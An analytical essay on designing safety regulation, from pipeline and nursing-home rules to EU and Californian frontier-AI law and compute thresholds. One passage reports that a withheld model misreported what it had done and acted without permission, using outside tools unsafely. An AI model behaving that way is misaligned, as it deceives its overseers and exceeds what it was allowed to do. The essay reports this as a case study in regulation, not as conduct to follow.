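# Whether Oversight Rules Can Track Real Risk, and the Limits of Rule-Based Compliance

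## Choosing the form of the rule

Governments set safety rules for activities such as building aircraft, running banks and developing AI models, and they send inspectors to check that firms follow them. Inspectors can rarely observe danger directly, so they check things that stand for it, such as a certificate, a completed form or a test score. These can drift away from the danger they were meant to show, and a firm can then comply fully without being safe.

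A regulator that has identified a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm, first has to decide what to require of the firms that create it. For a pipeline that might leak, it could specify which valve to install, cap the leakage, make the operator study its own pipeline and write a plan, or forbid leaks in general terms and fine any operator that has one. Inspectors will later check for whatever the regulator chose, so if it chose poorly, their findings won't match the actual danger, however diligent they are.

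### Four forms

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Transportation Research Board, 2018), which a committee of the US National Academies wrote for the federal pipeline regulator, offers a useful way to classify rules. A rule can require an action (a means) or an outcome (an end), and it can target one contributor to the harm (which the committee calls "micro") or the harm as a whole ("macro"). Together, these two distinctions give four forms of rule.

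| Form | Committee's label | Examples | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed means | Micro-means | Install a particular valve; inspect equipment at a fixed interval | Well-understood hazards that look alike from site to site | The remedy dates, or the danger lies between the items on the list |
| Required results | Micro-ends | Keep sulphur dioxide under a limit; show that everyone can leave a building in a set time | Results that somebody can measure before harm occurs | Nobody can measure the result in time |
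| Required management | Macro-means | Analyse the site's risks, write a safety programme, revise it at intervals | Complex hazards that differ from site to site | The plan stays on paper, or the regulator cannot judge it |
| General duties | Macro-ends | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Hazards that nobody has listed | The harm exceeds what the firm could ever pay |

Rules that prescribe specific means are the easiest to check. An inspector can see whether the operator has fitted a required valve and can read the date of its last test. But the valve is only a marker, an observable feature that stands in for the risk, and an operator can satisfy the requirement while the pipe corrodes elsewhere. A firm that finds a better device also has to wait for a waiver or a new rule before switching to it.

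As offshore rigs moved into deeper water and hotter, higher-pressure reservoirs, more of the danger came from particular combinations of equipment, crew and well, which a list of separate commands could not cover. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. Critics said the old rules had encouraged operators to do only what was on a checklist. The government had proposed a management requirement in 2006 and finished the rule in October 2010, six months after the blowout. The disaster happened under prescriptive rules, but this does not prove that the later rule would have prevented it. The Transportation Research Board committee acknowledges that accident counts can hardly settle the matter, because blowouts are too rare for the counts to show whether a rule works.

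Rules that require a result more directly address what the regulator cares about. A limit on oil in the water that a platform discharges lets the operator choose the separator and replace it with a cheaper one later. The committee also includes emissions taxes and tradable permits in this category, because they put a price on a measured output. All of these rules depend on measurement, which may be expensive or unreliable, and a firm may meet the limit only while somebody is measuring, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that ran their emission controls fully only during official tests.

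Under required management, an operator has to identify its risks, rank them, act on the ranking and keep records, but no clause sets a maximum number of ruptures. People misname this form more often than any other. The US pipeline agency calls its own version "performance-based", and many of the committee's members began their study mistakenly believing that such rules hold a firm to some safety outcome. The argument for required management is that the operator knows things about its own site that the regulator never will. But a small firm may have nobody who can do a risk analysis, and an agency without engineers may have nobody who can judge one.

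General duties rely on the threat of liability after something goes wrong. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury, but lets them decide how. The threat of liability can lead firms to take quite specific precautions, such as putting a warning sign beside a wet floor. It is less effective when a firm thinks an accident will never happen, or when bankruptcy would limit its losses. Penalties imposed after a catastrophe come too late to be the only control.

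Most regulators end up mixing the forms. The committee says that the standard lists of each form's advantages and disadvantages too often rest on anecdote, and that systematic research on which form works where is lacking. The two bodies of evidence below, on nursing homes and on New Zealand houses, are therefore more valuable than their size suggests.

### When precision pays for itself

A requirement of any form can be worded precisely or vaguely. A required result, for example, can be a set number of milligrams per litre or "no undue dampness". Lawyers call a precise requirement a rule, whose content the lawmaker fixes in advance, and a vague one a standard, whose content somebody decides case by case.

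Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between a rule and a standard as a question of when to work out what the law requires. A lawmaker who writes a rule does this work once, at the start, while a standard leaves the firm's advisers, the inspector and perhaps a court to do it again in every case. A rule therefore saves more work when there are many cases.

Take some invented figures. A rule costs 2 million to write, because the agency has to research the hazard and consult on the text, and then 100 per case to apply. A standard costs 100,000 to write and 2,000 per case, because each one needs an expert's judgement. For *n* cases the totals are:

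- rule: 2,000,000 + 100*n*
- standard: 100,000 + 2,000*n*

The rule costs 1.9 million more to write than the standard but saves 1,900 on each case, so the two break even at 1,000 cases, where each costs 2.1 million in total. At 100 cases, the standard costs 300,000 and the rule 2.01 million. At 10,000 cases, the standard costs 20.1 million and the rule 3 million.

The break-even point also determines how long a rule has to last. A rule recovers its cost in one year if there are 1,000 cases a year, but takes 20 years if there are only 50. If the technology changes before then, the agency has to pay for a second rule without having recovered the cost of the first.

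This calculation leaves out wrong decisions, which are the reason for regulating carefully. A rule can be over-inclusive, catching cases that are not dangerous, or under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones. Suppose the rule gets 5 percent of cases wrong and the standard 2 percent, and each error costs society 50,000. Errors then add 2,500 to the average cost of a case under the rule and 1,000 under the standard. The rule's advantage per case shrinks from 1,900 to 400, and the break-even point rises from 1,000 cases to 4,750. With these error rates, if an error costs more than about 63,000, the rule never catches up, however many cases there are.

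That calculation assumes that the expert applying the standard is more accurate than the rule. If inspectors apply the standard erratically and get 8 percent of cases wrong, then at 50,000 per error the rule becomes the better choice after only about 560 cases. The choice therefore depends heavily on how well real inspectors apply precise rules and vague standards, which the arithmetic cannot establish.

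Kaplow adds that a rule fixed in advance need not be crude. In theory, a lawmaker who finds a simple rule over-inclusive can add exceptions and sub-cases until it draws the same lines that a careful judge would. American nursing-home regulators tried adding detail in this way for about two decades.

### Nursing homes and the cost of too many rules

In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared nursing-home inspection in Australia and the United States. In 1987, after a run of scandals and two parliamentary enquiries, Australia adopted 31 broad standards that governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated. One requires staff to respect residents' dignity, and another concerns a homelike environment. Critics called the standards "motherhood statements", and the two researchers at first agreed.

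American rules, by contrast, had become more numerous and specific. Each time a home complained that a vague requirement had produced an unfair rating, or a consumer group complained that it could not be enforced, officials split the requirement into narrower ones. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal requirements. A reform that year cut them to 357, but legislation in 1987 added many more. Including state rules, most American inspectors were checking over a thousand requirements.

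To measure agreement in Australia, the researchers sent an independent rater, an experienced nurse, into about 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. The two sides could not discuss the standards during the visit. Each then rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The researchers compared the ratings three times: blind, after the two sides had conferred, and after the home had responded. The reliability coefficient for the total score across all 31 standards was 0.93 blind and 0.96 after conferring, where 1 means perfect consistency. Blind agreement was 88 percent on the homelike environment standard, which nobody had expected inspectors to rate consistently.

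The American figures are much lower than these. In a Wisconsin project, state inspectors and a federal team visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and cited 437 deficiencies between them, but agreed on only 8 percent. In Tennessee, a second team entered 21 homes a day after the first and repeated only 25 percent of the first team's citations. Agreement was highest in New York and Massachusetts, where two teams visited 13 homes together and agreed on 58 percent of the deficiencies.

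The two countries' percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake. The American studies count overlap among the faults cited, while the Australian percentages count every rating, including those where both sides were satisfied. If two teams checked 500 requirements and each cited 20, with 5 citations in common, they would agree 25 percent of the time on the Tennessee measure. On the Australian measure, the same teams would agree on 470 of the 500 items, or 94 percent.

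Even so, the Australian result holds up fairly well. Fewer than half of homes earned a "met" on 12 of the 31 standards, so raters had plenty of room to disagree, and they agreed on bad ratings about as readily as on good ones. The homes they rated also tended to be troubled ones, meeting 18 standards on average, compared with 23 for homes in general. The delay between visits doesn't explain the American disagreements either, because the second teams in Wisconsin and Tennessee found more faults than the first, although homes had had time to fix things. It seems safe to say that Australian ratings were consistent and American citations were not, but these studies don't establish how big the difference was.

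The researchers watched 103 inspections, and what they saw makes the result easier to believe. An American team could not keep a thousand requirements in mind. Inspectors forgot some entirely and cited a familiar few repeatedly; one inspector estimated that 10 percent were in regular use. Inspectors found faults in their own fields, such as nursing or pharmacy. Typically the team formed an overall view of what was wrong, looked for a numbered requirement that covered it, and marked the rest "met" without discussion. In one home the food was so bad that the team did not have time to examine it properly before its deadline, so it rated every dietary requirement as met and booked a dietician for two weeks later.

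Detailed rules therefore gave inspectors more freedom. With several overlapping requirements to choose from, an inspector could write up the same fault once, three times or not at all, depending on how hard the home seemed to be trying. The Australian teams had to go through all 31 standards together, list the evidence for and against the home meeting each one, and explain the ratings to its managers. If they had no evidence on a standard, they had to collect some.

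Precise instructions for gathering evidence also caused problems. If a protocol counts how many residents attend activities, managers can wheel in sleeping residents to raise the count. In New York, evaluators recorded that an inspector had departed from protocol because she found poor care by watching a wound being treated, when the instructions called only for reading the chart. Until 1990, American inspectors had to pick residents at random. One team stopped picking for 37 minutes to argue about whether group therapy counted as physical therapy, and some inspectors quietly added a neglected resident to the sample.

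It is unclear how widely these findings apply. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that all the studies were small and flawed and that their hypothesis may be wrong. They found almost no comparable data on any other inspectorate. They also distinguish reliability, which is whether two inspectors agree, from validity, which is whether they are right. Australian inspectors consistently missed problems that a shallow look could not reveal. American inspectors, who had to watch medicines being handed out, sometimes found error rates of 10 percent or more, a problem Australian inspectors never detected. Australian inspectors also agreed only within each state, and the researchers suspected serious differences between states.

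The limit on inspectors' attention is the part that seems likely to generalise. An Australian visit lasted about six and a half hours, or roughly 12 minutes for each standard. If the same visit had to cover a thousand requirements, each would get 23 seconds, and with ten times the hours each would get about four minutes. An inspector of banks or mines would face the same limit.

The vague standards succeeded for more local reasons. Most of the inspectors had trained as nurses, and 93 percent of the directors who ran the homes had taken a course on the standards. The homes were small, with a median of 38 beds. Most importantly, inspectors could observe the outcome on the day of the visit, and residents could describe it. Two inspectors can agree on whether residents like the food, but they have no equivalent way to find out whether a well will blow out in six years.

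### Results that nobody can measure in time

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a code of broad required results, though it could take years to see whether a building had achieved them. Outside walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Cladding had to last at least 15 years, and the structural frame 50. Builders could follow a published solution or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another design would meet the code.

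Builders took up a style with flat plaster-like cladding, little or no roof overhang, and no gap behind the cladding for water to drain out. From the mid-1990s many also framed houses in untreated pine, which rots quickly once wet. The certifier had to decide, from drawings and a few site visits, whether a wall not yet tested by rain would stay dry for 15 years. At sign-off, a wall that would later rot looked the same as a sound one. By the time an official inquiry reported in 2002, thousands of owners had rotting frames. In 2009 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers put the likely total at 42,000 homes and the cost at about 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars.

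Australia's nursing home rules and New Zealand's building rules both set broad outcomes and relied on a trained person to judge whether they were met. Australian inspectors could find the evidence in the nursing home when they visited, but in New Zealand it appeared long after the builder had left. By then the building company had often dissolved, which also weakened the threat of liability that might have kept everyone careful.

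The form of the code was only partly to blame. Untreated framing spread partly because a timber standard, itself a prescribed means, wrongly listed it as acceptable. Skills were also lacking, and private certifiers competed for builders' business. To fix the problem, New Zealand kept the required result and restored prescribed means alongside it. Under the guidance that followed, a designer scores a wall for wind exposure, number of storeys, width of eaves and a few other features, and a wall with a high score needs a drained cavity. The cavity is again a marker, with a marker's weaknesses, but an inspector can check it before the wall is exposed to rain.

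### Frontier AI

Rules for the most capable AI models face a more severe version of New Zealand's difficulty. The harms that worry regulators most, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, are rare or have not happened yet, and no settled test predicts them.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) conclude that governments should begin with broad principles and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. A principle might require developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level, while a rule might name the protocol for testing a model before release. They say that starting with principles requires regulators and outside experts to watch closely how companies interpret them, and governments to build expertise fast. They would also vary the approach by topic. Lawmakers can already list the facts a developer must report about a model, so that can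 be a rule now, but nobody yet knows enough about dangerous training data to prescribe how to filter it.

Their "principles" cover more than one of the four forms. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a general duty. Their suggestion that a developer submit a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) before deployment is required management. The difference matters because a general duty gives an inspector nothing to examine until something goes wrong.

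Schuett and colleagues set out seven assumptions behind their advice and say that anyone who rejects one might reasonably prefer more rules. Several are easy to accept. The risks change quickly, safety methods are young, and developers know more than regulators do. The arithmetic above also supports their advice. With a handful of companies making perhaps 50 major release decisions a year, a rule on those invented figures would have to stay right for 20 years to be worth writing, which is unlikely for a rule about AI.

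Two assumptions look weaker. One is that developers' incentives differ from the public's, which the chapter acknowledges could support either approach. A company that neglects safety will game a rule, but it will also interpret a principle in its own favour. Having only a few large companies makes this worse. When the law's requirements are decided case by case, a large firm can act first and make its own practice the standard for what is reasonable. A rule fixed in advance is much harder to influence this way.

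The other is that regulators can judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate even if they could not have written those practices themselves. This is often true, but New Zealand assumed roughly the same about its building certifiers. Judging practices is easier than designing them only if the regulator can find out when they are bad, and the evidence of an AI model's rarest and worst failures may be as hidden as water behind a wall. Starting with principles therefore requires the additional expertise inside government that they call for. Without it, the approach comes close to leaving companies alone.

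Lawmakers in California and the European Union have mostly chosen rules that require companies to manage risk. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, what thresholds they use to decide that a model is dangerous, and what they do when a model crosses one. They must review the framework every year and report critical safety incidents to the state. The statute uses the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide which models it covers, but leaves each company to set the maximum level of danger. A company that violates its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to 1 million dollars. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge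 state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute.

The European version combines a broad legal duty with a voluntary code of practice. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The code, published in July 2025, turns this duty into a management process. Signatories agree to write a safety and security framework, define their own tiers of risk, decide in advance what level they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show it another way. The duties have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained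 the power in August 2026 to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

One objection to both laws is that a company that sets its own standards can set low ones. Some evidence against the most cynical version of this objection emerged on 28 September 2026. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within days or weeks. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks unaided, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

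This case shows that a company's own test can stop a product it was about to sell, so such tests are not always for show. One case can't show much more than that. The public hears about a model that a company holds back but seldom about a marginal result that somebody explained away, so outsiders can't tell how often the tests stop a release. The reported failure was also a regression from the previous model, which leaves open how dangerous either model is. OpenAI could give up this launch without giving up its business, because it expected its next models to be even more capable.

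The kind of failure also matters. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI's commercial interest matched the public interest here. A model that was pleasant, honest with its user and very good at helping that user design a pathogen would be a much harder case for a test the company wrote itself, and GPT-6.1 Astra is little evidence of how well such a test would work.

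It is also unclear whether either law would have made a difference. If the standard that the model failed to meet was part of OpenAI's published framework, releasing the model anyway would have risked a California penalty of up to 1 million dollars per violation, which is small compared with the income from a flagship model. If the standard existed only in internal policy, SB 53 would have allowed the company to lower it immediately.

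## Deciding who and what the rule covers

Lawmakers must decide which firms and products a rule covers, as well as what it requires. For the most capable AI models, California and the European Union both set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. For AI in sensitive work such as hiring and policing, the EU lists the uses its rules cover. New York City described the hiring software it wanted to regulate and left each employer to judge whether its software fits the description.

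Any of these boundaries can cover too much or too little. Mistaken exclusions tend to take longer to correct, because nobody inspects the excluded firms, so nobody collects the evidence that the rule should have covered them.

### A number

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk, unless its developer shows otherwise. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

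For an ordinary language model, anyone who knows two facts about it can estimate the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word-sized pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models fall on opposite sides of the EU line:

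- 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it
- 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times above it

Neither reaches the American figure.

A separate estimate, based on the hardware, multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the training time, and the share of peak speed achieved. Meta trained the larger model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. If they ran at 40 percent of that peak, the model would have crossed the EU threshold on the eighteenth day and finished training after about 67 days.

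*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, argues for using compute as a first filter. A developer has to book chips in advance, so it usually knows one to three weeks before the main training run that the model will exceed the threshold. Nobody can test for dangerous abilities that early because the model does not exist yet. Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold exempts small firms. An outsider can check a declared figure by comparing the two estimates, without seeing how the model works.

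They would use the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which the regulator would then examine by other means. Their own evidence suggests they are right to limit its role in this way. More compute reliably makes a model better at predicting text, and compute predicts average scores across many tasks fairly well, but it doesn't reliably predict performance on a single task, such as helping somebody make a pathogen.

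Compute figures are also hard to check in practice. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari points out that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Outsiders who lack those figures have to estimate compute from test scores. The research group Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, and its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 2.0 × 10^25, which is three times the true figure and on the wrong side of the EU line. The Commission's guidelines allow even a developer's own estimate to be off by up to 30 percent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). An honest report of 8 × 10^24 could therefore describe a model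 slightly above the line.

### Why the number drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and they keep building larger models. Over time, a fixed compute threshold can therefore become too high to catch models with a given ability and too low to single out the largest models. If efficiency tripled every year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. The largest training runs grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At 4.5-fold a year, the largest run after three years would be about 91 times its original size.

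A regulator would have to lower its threshold 27-fold over those three years to keep catching the same ability, but raise it 91-fold to cover only the leading models. A fixed threshold would miss more models with that ability while covering more that are no longer among the leaders. Erben and colleagues favour covering the leading models and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. They argue that society may have built defences against older abilities by the time the rule stops covering them, and that a regulator can examine only so many models. Those are fair reasons, but the rule would then leave out a dangerous ability once it takes little compute to achieve, which is also when the most people can get it.

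Models trained with relatively little compute can already be very capable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters active for each token. Since only active parameters count, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then built its R1 reasoning model on V3, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. The extra training took about 20 percent of R1's compute budget, so the total is still less than half the threshold.

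A developer can also use a large model to teach a small one. Suppose a model the size of the larger Llama writes 5 trillion tokens of text, and a 30-billion-parameter model then trains on them. Generating the text takes two operations per parameter per token, or 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the small model takes 0.9 × 10^24. The Commission's guidelines count both, for a total of 5.0 × 10^24, half the threshold. Adding the 3.8 × 10^25 used to train the large model would put the small one far over the threshold, but Erben and colleagues advise against it because nobody can say how much of that training the small model has effectively inherited.

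Modified models raise a similar problem. A company that alters somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger Llama, that would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the whole EU threshold. Yet when researchers adjusted a version of that model with a common technique for teaching it which answers people prefer, they used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or one eighty-thousandth of the original compute. The gains in that case were small, but Erben and colleagues warn that adjustments using so little compute can greatly strengthen particular abilities, including those that matter for systemic risk.

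Computation at the time of use may be the most serious difficulty. Many models give better answers when they use more computation on a question, and none of it counts as training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in computation during use is equivalent to increasing training computation by a factor of about 10^0.7, or 5. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that gets 10,000 times the usual computation on a problem would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or 10^26.8, FLOP. That is well above the American threshold, although the model's actual training computation is only a tenth of the EU threshold.

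Ord acknowledges that the rule of thumb has limits. Many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of computation, and the gains are largest where somebody can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Regulators would also find it hard to account for use in the threshold. They can classify a model once, but each user decides how much computation to use on a question. A single well-funded user could use enough to make an unregulated model dangerous on one problem, while everyone else used the model for harmless tasks.

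*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews these objections and keeps training compute as a first screen but rejects it as a complete system. That seems right, partly because the alternatives have their own gaps. Ansari rated twenty ways of overseeing models while they run and found none adequate against a well-resourced state that runs a model itself.

### How the EU line works in practice

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. It had numerical estimates for 25 of the 33, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26. The list also included models that were no longer advanced, such as Inflection-2 from 2023. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass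 the 10^25 threshold in the following months. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would pass it by the end of 2028.

The Commission has to examine every model the rule covers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's 2025 list, or two to four for each if the rule covered only the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind.

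Despite this, the threshold has not changed. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. EU lawmakers kept the figure when they amended the AI Act in July 2026, and it was still 10^25 when Ansari reviewed it that September. The Commission can change it without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which normally takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within three months.

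According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The same duties then apply as for a model above the threshold.

The other procedure lets a developer argue that a model meeting the threshold does not belong in the category. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can make its case in the same notification, for example with test scores or a forecast of the model's abilities based on its size. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The case is therefore easier to make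 for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than for one at 3.8 × 10^25. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and once more six months after that.

Rebuttal helps with models like Inflection-2, but each argument takes up staff time that the Commission could have spent on the most advanced models. Rebuttal compares a model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving, so every year there is a good argument for exempting more of the models above a fixed line.

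### A list of uses

The EU classifies most other AI systems by their purpose. The AI Act lists eight areas in which certain uses count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A separate category covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

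A list suits this kind of harm better than a compute threshold would. A small program that wrongly rejects benefit claims can do far more damage than a huge model that suggests recipes, even though it uses much less computation. But a list misses uses that nobody foresaw when lawmakers wrote it. The Commission can add new uses within the eight areas by delegated act, but a ninth area would need new legislation.

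Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on the purpose its supplier intends, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's account of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a general chatbot that its supplier never offered for hiring, the chatbot does not become a high-risk system for the supplier. The recruiter may take on the supplier's duties by changing the purpose, but someone would first have to discover the change to enforce them. Under the draft guidelines, putting a human in the process does not change a system's classification, and suppliers cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts.

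The list is also too broad, since much of the software used in schools and personnel offices does nothing important. The Act therefore lets a supplier exempt its own system if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. Systems that profile individuals never qualify. The exemption makes sense for software that flags exam marks which depart from a teacher's usual pattern, provided the school looks at each flag with an open mind. But if teachers come to accept every suggested correction, the software is in effect setting the marks, and the supplier's assessment will not show this because it was made before the sale.

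A supplier that claims the exemption has to record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Steptoe reports that the 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement, and that suppliers still have to name the ground for their exemption but no longer have to summarise why it applies. Other people can still see that a company has exempted itself, but they have much less information to use in disputing the exemption.

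The same amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the high-risk rules. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in the eight listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards and the bodies that would certify systems were not ready. This is a reasonable ground for delay, because a firm can't show that it meets an unfinished standard. But the delay also permanently changes which systems the law covers. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules apply to a system put on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that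 goes on sale in November 2027 and keeps the same design could stay exempt for as long as anyone uses it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The exemption for older systems spares firms the cost of rebuilding products that work, but a design's age is a poor indicator of its safety. A supplier might also put off an improvement because it would bring the whole system under the law.

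### A description that firms apply to themselves

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. An employer that uses one must get an independent audit of whether the tool favours one sex or race over another, publish a summary, and notify candidates.

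The city's consumer protection department defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. Suppose an employer gives 40 percent of the weight to a software score, 40 percent to an interview and 20 percent to experience. The law does not cover the tool, because the score does not outweigh the interview, but it would if the weights were 41 percent for the score and 39 percent for the interview. But if interviewers give almost everyone a 7 or an 8 while the software's scores run from 1 to 10, the software largely determines the ranking under either set of weights.

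The employer decides whether the rule applies and does not have to tell anybody the result. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers were using a covered tool. If all of them were, the 18 audit reports would mean that about 5 percent had complied. If half were, the rate would be about 9 percent, and if only 20 were, it would be 90 percent. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, a situation the researchers call "null compliance."

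The New York State Comptroller, who audits city agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement in December 2025. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Some of these may involve the same company, and they are only potential because auditors can seldom tell from a careers page how much weight a score carries in the final decision. Still, a few borderline cases can't explain so large a gap.

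The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, and complaining was difficult. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75 percent failed to reach the right place.

The law would have been much easier to enforce if its definition had relied on facts an outsider could see. For example, the city could have covered any employer that buys software to score applicants, however much weight the employer gives the score. This would have made some harmless users pay for audits, but the city could have used suppliers' customer lists to find out who was covered.

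### Correcting the boundary

The three methods differ in who benefits from their mistakes and who can see them. A compute threshold's mistakes are easy to see, since anyone can point to an obsolete model above it or a strong one below it, and the firms covered unnecessarily will complain. The list's mistakes are visible too, except where suppliers exempt themselves. When firms decide for themselves whether a description covers them, mistakes are harder to see and mostly favour the firms, because an employer that wrongly thinks it is covered pays for an audit, while one that wrongly thinks it is exempt pays nothing unless somebody investigates.

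Regular reviews are most useful when a rule relies on a numerical threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend two a year, considering how many models the threshold covers, what recent models can do and how much efficiency has improved. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary but sets no deadline, which makes it easy to delay. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but the changes take effect only if the legislature acts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds that a review should be able to change what is measured as well as the number. If computation at the time of use keeps growing in importance, no training compute threshold will be suitable, whatever its level.

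A threshold could also adjust automatically. Erben and colleagues mention setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that run was Grok-3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and six of the 25 models with numerical estimates would have exceeded it. Kumar and Manning expect this kind of threshold to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But one company's very large run could release its competitors from their duties overnight, even though their models would be no less dangerous. A threshold that followed the general trend in large runs would be less erratic.

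Using several triggers can reduce either kind of error, depending on how the law combines them. Imagine 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute threshold catches 7 of the dangerous models and 27 of the 90 harmless ones, while a test of abilities catches 8 and 9. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results on average are:

| A model is covered if it meets | Dangerous models covered (of 10) | Harmless models covered (of 90) |
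|---|---|---|
| The compute threshold | 7 | 27 |
| The ability test | 8 | 9 |
| Either one | 9.4 | 33.3 |
| Both | 5.6 | 2.7 |

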